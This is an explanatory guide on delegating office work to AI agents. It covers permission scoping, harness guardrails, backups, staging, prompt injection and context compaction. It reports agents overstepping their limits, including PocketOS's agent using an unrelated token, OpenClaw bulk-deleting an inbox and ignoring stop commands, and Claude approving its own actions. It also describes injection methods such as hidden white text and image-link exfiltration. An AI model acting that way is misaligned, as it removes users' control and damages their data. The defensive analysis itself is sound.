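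Using an agent takes time to brief it, check its work, and fix the errors the user catches, and the errors she misses can do harm. Delegating is only worthwhile if this time and harm together are less than the time she would spend doing the job by hand plus the harm from her own errors.

Suppose 30 tenants are behind on rent. The manager takes eight minutes to write to each and gets one letter in a hundred wrong. If a wrong letter goes out, she spends two hours on apologies and corrections. Briefing the agent takes her 20 minutes, and it gets one letter in ten wrong. When she checks its drafts, she catches nine errors in ten, and each takes five minutes to fix. These numbers are invented, and the results are in minutes.

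| Method | Writing or briefing | Checking | Fixing caught errors | Harm from missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 240 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 276 |
| Agent, three-minute check per letter | 20 | 90 | 14 | 36 | 160 |
| Agent, seven-minute check per letter | 20 | 210 | 14 | 36 | 280 |
| Agent, no checks | 20 | 0 | 0 | 360 | 380 |

The agent saves her almost two hours if she can check its work quickly. If she has to open the ledger and read the correspondence for each tenant, each check takes about seven minutes and she saves no time. The agent is equally good in both cases, so she couldn't tell from a better benchmark score whether checking would be quick or slow.

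Skipping the checks would be worthwhile only if the agent got fewer than about 7% of letters wrong. Twenty error-free trials aren't enough to establish that, because the error rate could still be as high as 14%. She would need 41 error-free trials. Averages are also a good guide only when she could absorb the harm many times over. If one wrong letter could start a lawsuit, she should check every letter, regardless of the figures in the table.

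Some experimental evidence suggests that delegation doesn't always save time. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 undergraduates 16 small tasks in a web application, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group used only the ordinary screens, another could also use an AI assistant, and the third was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. Students with the assistant clicked and scrolled much less, but the groups did not differ significantly in total time, which included writing the request, waiting for the assistant and checking the result. The tasks were tiny and the assistant ran on a small, cheap model, so the result may not hold for a day's work given to a leading model. It does fit the idea of a complexity floor, below which a task is too simple to be worth delegating.

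### Can anyone predict the failures?

The students in the same experiment didn't seem to consider risk when deciding which tasks to delegate. Dizon and colleagues found no significant relationship between the type of operation and whether a student delegated it, so students were about as likely to have the assistant delete a record as look one up. About half of the variation in use of the assistant came from differences between students. The records were fictional and the researchers had said the assistant could do the tasks, so the students had little reason to be careful. Still, people who delegate out of habit are unlikely to discover which tasks suit the agent.

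Even experts have trouble predicting how fast agents will improve. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR and whom few people are better placed than to make such a guess, forecast that the best 50% horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By 5 March she considered the forecast much too conservative. Naam thinks forecasters usually expect too much, because they extend benchmark trends to messy work. Both could be right, as agents may be improving faster than experts expect on tasks with a clear answer while remaining less useful than those tasks suggest. Either way, a user who last tried an agent a year ago shouldn't put much weight on her impression.

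An agent may not give a reliable answer when asked whether a task suits it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, and that a habit of agreeing with the user may make an agent reluctant to turn down a request. Replit's agent, for example, confidently but wrongly told Jason Lemkin that a rollback would not work.

A user can measure an agent's overconfidence by asking for its chance of success before each trial task and recording the answer. If it says 90% every time and completes 14 tasks out of 20, she should treat its 90% as something like 70%. If it gives lower numbers for the tasks it then fails, its forecasts can help her decide which results to check first, even if the numbers are too high overall. She has to check the results herself or against records, because an agent that misjudges its chances may also misjudge its results.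 A second model isn't a safe substitute when the work needs judgement. In METR's update, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The unpaid invoices

The parts of the manager's request suit an agent to very different degrees. Finding overdue invoices has a clear answer, and she can check it in a minute by comparing the number of tenants and the total owed with the accounts software's report of overdue payments. That comparison would also reveal missing tenants, which reading the letters one by one would not.

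Drafting routine reminders also suits the agent, if it puts the amount, the due date and the last payment next to each draft. She can then check a letter in three minutes instead of seven, because she doesn't have to look anything up. She can try this first on last month's invoices, where she already knows who had paid and who had a grievance, and she should deliberately include the awkward cases. The agent should produce only drafts during the trial.

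Deciding who shouldn't get a letter is the part of the task that suits the agent least. If the agent reports that a tenant is disputing a bill, she can read the email it cites, but if it finds no dispute, it has no email to cite, and the tenant may have complained by telephone. She probably knows about most of the disputes already, so it would be quicker to list those tenants herself and keep them out of the task. If she still has to open each tenant's correspondence before she trusts a draft, she might as well write the letters herself.

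## What can the agent reach, and what could not be undone?

An agent that drafts reminders well can still damage the ledger if it has edit access. Agents usually have far more access than the task needs, because people tend to connect a whole mailbox when the job concerns thirty emails. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for corporate security chiefs, measures the danger by the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing an agent can finish before it needs another independent decision. Letting the agent send its drafts, rather than only save them, could raise that effect from a bad draft to a wrong letter to every tenant.

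### Listing the reach

It is easiest to start with the agent's tools. Most products have a settings page that shows each connection and the actions it offers, and the user can list each action as reading, changing, deleting, sending or spending. One connection often allows several of these. OpenAI warns that approving a familiar service isn't the same as approving every action it offers, and that an update can add a write action to a connection that was read-only when the user approved it. The user's list may therefore become outdated.

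A careful person should next check which accounts the agent is signed in to. An agent that operates the user's own browser can generally use any website where that browser is signed in, whether or not the site appears on the connections page. Access to a mailbox needs particular care because many websites send password-reset links by email, so whoever controls the mailbox may be able to get into other accounts too.

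Credentials stored in files are harder to find because people rarely think of them as access. The agent at PocketOS used a token from a file unrelated to its task. A user can search the folders the agent will see for words like "password", "login" and "key", and a programmer can also look for .env files, which often hold programs' credentials. The search will miss a password in a scanned letter. If the search finds a password, changing it is safer than moving the file, because any forgotten copies of the old one will stop working.

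The next step is to find out what each credential permits beyond its stated purpose. A token's name does not limit what the token can do, as PocketOS learned from one intended for managing web domains. The service's settings usually show the role or permissions attached to an account. If they offer no way to limit a credential, the user should assume it can do everything the account can.

Some dangers appear only when items on the list are combined. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before it sends anything limits one kind of harm, but the agent has still read sensitive records and might disclose them by another permitted route. An agent that can read private documents and also contact outside websites can leak those documents, even if each permission looks harmless on its own.

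An agent may also have permission to do something that isn't part of its task. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. A rule that a person must approve new commitments would prevent this, whereas a spending cap would not.

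### Giving the agent less

Least privilege, a principle much older than AI agents, means giving a person or program only the access the job requires. The usual way of setting up an agent violates it, because the agent signs in as the user and can do everything the user can.

Red Hat, a software company, calls this impersonation and contrasts it with delegation, in which the agent has its own identity and permissions. Under Red Hat's scheme, the agent can use only the permissions it shares with the user. In the company's demonstration, a user called Bob may open finance and administration documents, and a summarising agent may open finance and engineering documents. Bob can open three of the five documents himself. When he delegates to the agent, it can open only two, because it is limited to the finance documents and those open to everybody.

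A small office can get some of the same benefit without special software by giving the agent its own login to the accounts program, with a role that can view invoices but not edit them. Restricting the agent to permissions it shares with the user limits what it can reach, but if Bob and the agent are both allowed to delete finance documents, the agent can still delete them by mistake.

OpenAI recommends credentials that expire soon and work only for the task at hand. These give the agent, or anyone who steals them, less opportunity to do damage.

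The main argument against strict limits is that nobody knows in advance what an agent will need. Zhong and colleagues make this argument about coding, where a program may need files scattered across the computer, and tight restrictions can lead people to switch protection off, as the Cursor user did with delete protection. The objection is serious for open-ended programming work but weaker for the lettings manager, whose agent needs a list of overdue invoices, some email and a letter template. If the agent turns out to need something else, she can add it with only a short delay.

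### Why a protective setting may not protect

Zhong and colleagues describe three guardrails in current harnesses. Policies on the built-in tools, such as the file editor, can allow, refuse or require approval for each use. A filter checks typed commands against a list of patterns before they run, and a sandbox contains the commands that do run.

They compared the defaults of six harnesses in early 2026. The middle columns of this table apply only to built-in tools.

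| Harness | Changing a project file | Using a file outside the project | Sandbox for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Off unless switched on |
| Codex | Allows | Asks to read, refuses to write | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | Off unless switched on |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | Off unless switched on |

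"Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again outside. Products differ enough that habits learned on one can be dangerous on another. Someone used to Gemini CLI refusing to open files outside the project might wrongly expect Cursor to refuse too.

Each guardrail also has a gap that its name doesn't suggest. For example, policies on built-in tools don't cover typed commands. Many of the file-damage reports showed this, and the University of Vermont warns Claude Code users about it.

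A command filter checks the text of a command, not its effect. Many different commands can delete a file, and a harmless-looking one can start a script that does almost anything. Such filters failed in 52 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. Adding rules doesn't solve the problem, since the longest default lists already have well over a hundred.

A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it, and the agent can still ruin any file the sandbox lets it change. Claude Code's sandbox covers typed commands, but Anthropic lists the built-in file and web tools among the things that run outside it. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because the computer lacks a component, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands anyway, so a user who misses the warning may think the sandbox is still on. Claude Code can be set to stop instead.

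Codex starts with tighter limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its network access is off by default, and its sandbox typically limits it to the current working folder. Users can also block Codex from reading chosen files, such as those holding passwords, while still letting it write elsewhere in the folder. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows expected network destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

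Defaults also change quickly, and the Claude Code row in the table is already out of date. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on most plans would start in auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Most of Anthropic's other Claude apps followed from late October. Claude Code now edits files in its working folder without asking unless the user chooses another mode. Anthropic made the change because, it says, people stop reading approval requests when they get too many. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

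The classifier's default rules are worth reading before you rely on it. According to Anthropic's documentation, it blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, mass-deleting data in cloud storage, and sending sensitive data to outside addresses. It allows the agent to read a .env file and use the credentials there with the service they belong to. So an agent that found a powerful token in such a file could use it, and the classifier would have to catch the harmful command when the agent tried to run it.

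The classifier also considers limits the user states in conversation, such as an instruction not to publish anything yet. But it rereads them from the conversation each time, so a limit can disappear when compaction shortens the conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which applies in every mode. A rule that denies a whole tool, such as the email-sending tool, is easier to trust than one meant to cover every dangerous command.

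### What the user can't set

Some limits that a careful person would want don't exist in the product. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in chat and agent modes.

Researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode used. Agent mode opened Gmail in that browser without asking for approval, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before doing the same kind of thing. Someone who had set permissions for chat would have gained no protection in agent mode.

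The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user. In the documented case, it created an email draft and, when asked why, replied that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft is harmless, but the user couldn't turn this behaviour off, and the label implied a stricter check. Only "Blocked" reliably prevented Claude from deciding for itself whether to use a tool.

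Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, they found no way to withdraw that permission within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session kept it and could use it again if reopened.

Automatic review was more transparent in Codex, where it was off by default and had its own switch. But the switch applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't use automatic review for file searches and still personally approve sending messages.

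The research proposals don't offer a ready alternative. Michael and Roesner looked for systems that demand little effort from the user, state their rules in a precise formal language, and enforce them with ordinary code instead of another AI's judgement, but none of the 21 proposals did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it, whereas most of the commercial products did.

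These observations were made from outside closed products six months ago, and the companies have since changed some of those products. They are more useful as a list of things to test than as a description of today's settings. The lettings manager could ask her agent to send an email to her own address and see whether it asks for approval first. If it sends the email without asking, she will know that it doesn't always ask, though a single request for approval wouldn't prove that it always does.

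### Which actions deserve the most care?

How much freedom the agent should have to take an action depends largely on whether the user can undo it and whether anybody outside sees it.

| | Only the office sees it | Outsiders see it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager can undo it | Saving a draft, moving an email to another folder | Advertising a flat at the wrong rent |
| She can't undo it | Deleting the only copy of an inspection report | Sending a letter, paying the wrong person |

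A person can let an agent save drafts freely. The agent should ask her before publishing an advertisement, because she can take it down but can't make people forget the price. She can make deleting a report safer by keeping a good backup. She should send letters herself, because no preparation will let her recover one after it is sent.

Whether an action can be undone may depend on how the agent performs it. PocketOS's hosting company delayed deletions for 48 hours, but only if they were made by hand. The manager can easily test this by putting a worthless file in the shared folder, having the agent delete it, and trying to get it back.

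*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) provides some evidence that users care about the same two properties. In the study, 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work with files, run commands and send messages. The tasks were finding a payment deadline in a folder, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule, and checking whether an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several scales.

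Emailing the professor scored lowest for trust, at 3.10, and by far the highest for wanting the agent to ask before acting, at 4.65. The other four tasks scored between 3.80 and 3.95 for trust and between 2.40 and 2.85 for asking first. The researchers had rated the assignment check as higher-stakes than the email, but it scored lowest for asking first. In that task, the agent only named the file to submit, and the student could check its answer before using it.

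All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking. One had told it to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user is unhappy that the agent acted, even if competently. A milder form appeared with the schedule, when eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for.

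The study can't show that irreversibility and outside visibility caused the difference. Only one task had both properties, and every student did the tasks in the same order. The email task also received the lowest rating for success (3.70, when no other task scored below 4.30), so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse result. The students came from one university, the messages went to a test account, and this version of OpenClaw sent email without showing it first. More fundamentally, the ratings measure discomfort, not harm. The main reason to treat sent letters differently from drafts is that nobody can recall a sent letter, and the study also suggests that users recognise this once they have watched an agent send a message.

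### When does a backup count?

A backup lets the user recover deleted or overwritten data only if the agent can't damage both copies. It therefore has to be stored separately from the original, which PocketOS's main backups were not. A folder that syncs with a cloud service has a similar weakness, since the service may copy a deletion to every device. Many services keep deleted files for a while, but the user needs to know how long, and whether the agent can empty the bin.

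The copy also has to be outside the agent's reach. A second folder on the same disk is separate from the original, but the agent may be able to open it. Programmers often rely on git, but Zhong and colleagues point out that it keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete or overwrite. Git also leaves out any files the user has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. A copy on a drive that the user unplugs before the agent starts meets both conditions.

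Finally, somebody needs to have tested the backup by restoring a file from it and opening that file, which takes a few minutes. The production company behind TV4's missing season seems not to have discovered that its backup didn't work until it needed it. For accounts software that runs on someone else's servers, the equivalent is to export the ledger before the agent starts and check that the export is complete. Even then, the exported spreadsheet may be enough to correct the entries by hand but not to load them back in automatically.

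The copy should also be recent. How recent depends on how much work the user is willing to repeat. None of this helps once a password has leaked or a letter has reached a tenant's inbox.

### Letting changes wait

Staging means holding the agent's changes in a separate place until a person accepts them. A drafts folder is a familiar example. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which stages changes to a whole file system. It is named after "YOLO mode", the nickname for running an agent with approvals switched off.

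When an agent changes a file, YoloFS leaves the original alone and records the change elsewhere. The agent sees the changed version and continues as if the original had been changed. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them; the agent can't accept them itself.

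Reading a secret can't be staged, because it can't be undone. When a command tries to open a file in a sensitive location, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that file. The user learns more from this than from being asked about a command whose effects neither they nor the agent can see.

In 11 test tasks, an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. One was a code-checking program that also deleted source files. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, including one in which a script deleted the source folder after copying it elsewhere. Those changes were still waiting for review, so the originals were safe. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks.

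A program played the user's role, so we don't know whether a person would have rejected the three bad changes. When Codex asked permission to run a harmful command, Zhong and colleagues didn't count it as a success, because the request didn't reveal the harm and the user might have agreed. We should treat their own three cases with some of the same caution, although a list that shows a deleted folder gives the user much more information. The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, and in a real project the deletion might be one of hundreds of lines in that list.

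Holding changes back with YoloFS didn't make routine work worse. On 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation such as copying or searching, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. The user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, down from 0.9 without it. Codex without YoloFS had a 100% success rate and the same 0.4 interruptions, so whether YoloFS reduces interruptions depends on which product a person uses now.

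YoloFS runs only on Linux and protects only files, so it wouldn't help in the lettings office, but the same idea is easy to apply there. The agent can work on a copy of a spreadsheet, save letters as drafts, or list the ledger entries it would change without changing them. The manager can then review the actual result before it takes effect, which is far more useful than being asked whether the agent may run a tool.

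### What official and company guidance recommends

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Their examples of excessive permission are modest: a calendar assistant that can see everybody's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

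One of their scenarios shows how this goes wrong without any technical attack. A company gives an agent wide write access so that it can install software updates. An employee asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The employee has no authority to delete the logs, but the agent's permissions allow it, so the agent deletes the record a security team would need later.

The agencies want a person to approve any action that is high-impact or hard to reverse, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. Michael and Roesner observed Claude inferring approval from the user's request, which falls short of that. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. Many accounting programs can send payment reminders on a schedule, without the risk that an agent will look for passwords in a shared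 folder.

OpenAI's guide is more permissive. It has no general rule against sensitive work, but recommends an independent check before an agent sends money, changes records or contacts customers. It also suggests expanding an agent's access as evidence grows that the limits work. OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in a rule that lets customers use them widely. The agencies have the opposite bias, because they would share the blame for a disaster but gain nothing when agents save office workers time.

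A strict reading of the agencies' rule would forbid the manager's task, because rent arrears are sensitive personal information. The agencies wrote mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and most small businesses will find the rule too strict to follow. OpenAI's three checkpoints fit her situation better, because the agent may read and draft while a person approves payments, changes to the ledger and letters to tenants. Both documents support narrow access and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and there is little reason to accept weaker safeguards than these.

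### The lettings office, before and after

The manager's list might look like this once she has been through the settings and asked the owner about the connections he made.

| Connection | What the agent can do now | What the task needs | Change before starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read, send and delete all mail | Read tenants' messages, save drafts | Block sending and deleting |
| Shared folder | Read, change and delete every file, including a note with the bank login | One letter template | Connect a new folder holding only a copy of the template |
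| Accounts software | View and edit every entry | The list of overdue invoices | Export the list and disconnect the software |
| Web access | Open any site | Nothing | Switch it off |

Before these changes, the agent could have sent a threatening letter to every tenant, altered the ledger, or found the bank login and tried to use it. Now the worst it can do is write bad drafts. The manager should also change the bank password, since anyone on the staff could have copied the note.

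The restrictions add little work for her. Exporting the list takes a minute or two, and she was going to check every letter anyway, so pressing "send" herself adds a few seconds to each. If her product can't let the agent read email without also letting it send, she can disconnect the mailbox and paste in the relevant messages. That would be tedious for 300 tenants but manageable for 30.

Her reduced list still includes a mailbox full of private correspondence. The agent will pass some of it to the company that runs the model, even if she blocks it from sending email. She could narrow its access further by moving the relevant messages into one folder and sharing only that folder, though many connections don't allow this.

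When the letters have gone out, she should end the task and also withdraw the agent's access. OpenAI notes that ending a task may leave a working access token behind, and that cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way. If her agent keeps folder permissions in old sessions, as Claude Cowork did, she should avoid reopening this session for an unrelated job.

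## Can the agent's reading material be trusted, and will its instructions last?

With the new settings, the manager's agent can no longer send or delete email, but text from the mailbox still enters its context. Context integrity means the context is authentic and current, and still includes what the user asked for. It fails if somebody plants an instruction in the material, if the agent treats wrong or outdated material as fact, or if, during a long session, the user's instructions drop out of the context or the agent gives other text priority over them.

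### How planted text turns into an action

An attacker can attempt prompt injection without breaking into anything, by sending the lettings office an email that contains a sentence phrased as an instruction, perhaps in white letters so that a person wouldn't notice it. When the agent later searches the inbox for messages about rent, the email's text enters its context. If the planted sentence influences the model's next action, the model makes an ordinary tool call, such as a request to forward some messages. The harness carries it out with the manager's access, because nothing in the call shows what prompted it.

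The programmer Simon Willison helped name the attack after SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects something like a surname. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because databases accept commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that everything ends up in one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Harnesses label the user's words and the tool results differently, and developers train models to give the labels weight. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence, so training makes the model likely, but not certain, to respect them.

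Better labels wouldn't fully solve the problem, because users often want an agent to act on what it reads. If a tenant emails to say she has moved and asks for letters to go to her new address, the agent should probably send them there. But an attacker can make the same request in her name, and the two emails may look identical.

### What else the agent reads

Web pages and documents can carry planted text as easily as email can. In a 2025 demonstration against the note-taking product Notion, the user only had to ask the agent to summarize a PDF. White text on the PDF's white background led the agent to send a private client list to an outside address through its web search tool. Pasting a document into a plain text editor will often reveal hidden text, but doing this for years of correspondence is impractical.

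Add-on skills are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts the agent can run. They are riskier than email because the user installs them so that the agent will follow them. OpenClaw users share thousands of skills, and Willison warns that a skill can steal the user's cryptocurrency.

The model also chooses tools by reading their names and descriptions, which the tools' developers write. Many agents connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that no central authority checks whether those descriptions fully cover what the tools do. The Australian Signals Directorate says that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that a tool can send instructions back to the model along with its results.

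Saved memory consists of notes that the harness keeps from one session and loads into later ones. If an agent saves a planted instruction or a mistaken fact as a note, starting a new session won't remove it. Memory can also contain personal details worth stealing. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a web page could get the Claude chatbot to reveal the user's name, home city and employer to the site's owner by following links that spelled them out one letter at a time. Anthropic has since blocked this method.

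### Two tests for a dangerous combination

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out. An attacker can plant text in the untrusted content that makes the agent collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Willison advises removing one of the three, and he thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove.

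Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this by recommending that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, such as by a person who approves its actions.

The main difference is that Meta also counts changes. The tests therefore give different results for some versions of the lettings agent.

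| What the agent can do | Willison's test | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Read tenants' email and send letters | Fails | Fails |
| Read tenants' email and delete it, with no way to send anything | Passes | Fails |
| Read tenants' email and write drafts that the manager reviews | Passes | Passes |
| Edit the ledger, reading only files the manager has checked | Passes | Passes |

Willison's test misses the deletion in the second row because he designed it to prevent theft. Neither test catches an agent that ruins the ledger by mistake, as in the last row. The PocketOS deletion involved no attacker. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover agent mistakes, excessive privileges, or a user who approves a request without reading it. But the rule's diagram labels any combination of two properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). An agent that reads strangers' web pages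 and can publish advertisements has only two, but a planted instruction could still make it publish something false in the office's name.

The manager's original setup had all three properties on both lists. The mailbox held private correspondence, anyone could write to it, and the agent could send letters. Blocking sending and switching off web access makes the setup similar to one of Meta's solutions for a hypothetical email assistant, in which a person checks each draft before it goes out. Meta also suggests letting the agent read only messages from trusted senders. That would exclude strangers but not tenants, and a tenant who owes three months' rent has a motive to plant text saying he has paid.

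A draft can still do harm, because planted text could lead the agent to change the bank account number in a reminder, and the manager might overlook it while checking the amount and tone. Thirty letters with a fraudster's account number would be very serious for the tenants, even though Meta treats misinformation in an agent's response as a less serious outcome. The manager should compare the account number in every letter with the one on her bank statement.

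A draft can also leak data. Willison notes that loading an image from a website is enough to pass information to whoever runs the site. In May 2026 researchers showed that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and that an image in such an email could leak links to the user's files when the user opened the message. The manager can ask for drafts in plain text, but stopping her mail program from loading images automatically is safer because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

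### How often do attacks succeed?

Developers now publish success rates for attacks on their models. A rate means little unless you also know how many attempts the attacker was allowed and what kind of work the agent was doing.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan's benchmark | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
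| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI's tests of planted text | Average per attempt | 3.77% |

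Gray Swan is a security firm. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the Opus 4.5 figures, and its *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compares Opus 4.8 with Opus 5. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the GPT-5.6 figure and explains that it measures attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach. The tests differ too much to compare Anthropic and OpenAI fairly, and both companies have since released newer models.

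Even a low success rate matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. For Opus 4.5, which starts at 4.7%, the same calculation predicts 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. Attacks probably always fail in some situations and succeed quickly in others, so the formula overstates the risk from repeated attacks on one target. This is less reassuring when an attacker sends one email to 10,000 offices. With a 1% success rate, he can expect to get into about 100 of them, whether or not the attempts are independent.

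Several recent tests found no successful attacks. Anthropic reported none against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. It also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, and none of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded. If those attempts were independent, the result would rule out a success rate above 0.4% at 95% confidence. If attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 72 trials and rules out only rates above about 4%.

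In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison says he would like more independent confirmation. He describes an attack in which instructions for testing a piece of software include an ordinary-looking download step, and the downloaded program steals the data. He doubts any version of auto mode could stop it. He has also written that 99% is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

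That standard suits a bank better than a lettings office, which few people will attack a hundred times. Current models are also much safer with a stranger's email than those of a year ago. But the strongest results are for coding and browsing with particular products, and Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 78.6% when the work changed from coding to operating a screen. The manager should look for a figure that matches her kind of agent. If she can't find one, she should assume that an attack could succeed and keep the agent blocked from sending messages.

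### When honest material is wrong

The agent can read something false even if nobody attacks the office. Working from an exported list of overdue invoices protects the ledger, but the list doesn't update after the export. If a tenant pays an hour later, the agent will draft a reminder for a debt that no longer exists. She should export the list just before she starts and check the day's payments again before she sends anything.

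Old documents cause similar problems. The shared folder may hold two letter templates, one with last year's bank details. If neither is dated, even an excellent model can't tell which is current. Saved memory also goes out of date. A note made in March that a tenant has a payment plan may be wrong by June.

Leaving a doubtful document out of the folder is more reliable than telling the agent to trust it less. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found none that let users label sources by how far to trust them, although researchers have proposed such systems in eight papers. The manager can write in the brief that the ledger outranks anything a tenant claims, but that is only one more piece of text for the model to take into account.

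### The deleted inbox

The best-known case of a lost instruction happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety as a director of alignment at Meta. After using OpenClaw for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting and archiving messages in bulk. A screenshot that Willison (2026) describes shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer to shut it down.

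Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. News reports have repeated this as fact, but it rests on her word. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* presents it as her belief, and AIChief notes that TechCrunch couldn't independently verify what happened to the inbox. Yue also left open another possible cause. She had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's rule files but thought she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

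The agent's account seems to contradict hers. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that when she asked whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question restated the rule, so the agent could have given that reply whether or not the rule had survived compaction. Its failure to stop when she told it to is harder to explain. Those messages were new, so a summary of older messages can't have dropped them. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished its turn, but the published accounts don't establish whether it did.

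An experiment makes Yue's explanation more plausible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent an inbox and asked it to suggest deletions but delete nothing until told to. When the context reached 100,000 tokens, they compacted it into a summary, then sent a message that told the agent to continue but didn't authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted email afterwards in 30. The instruction to wait survived in only 25 of the summaries. The agent deleted email in two of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75.

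Repeating the rule in the next message reduced the number of sessions in which the agent deleted email from 30 to 13. The summaries may explain why it still deleted email in those 13. In one session that Wang and colleagues show in full, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam, and a short reminder may not outweigh a page of context about deleting email.

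Compaction can therefore cause this failure, and it probably did in Yue's case, though it doesn't explain why the agent ignored her messages. She could not have known when compaction would happen or what it would drop, but she could have seen beforehand that her real inbox was much larger than the toy one, that the agent could delete mail, and that her rule existed only as a chat message. She called it a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success had made her overconfident.

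### What compaction tends to drop

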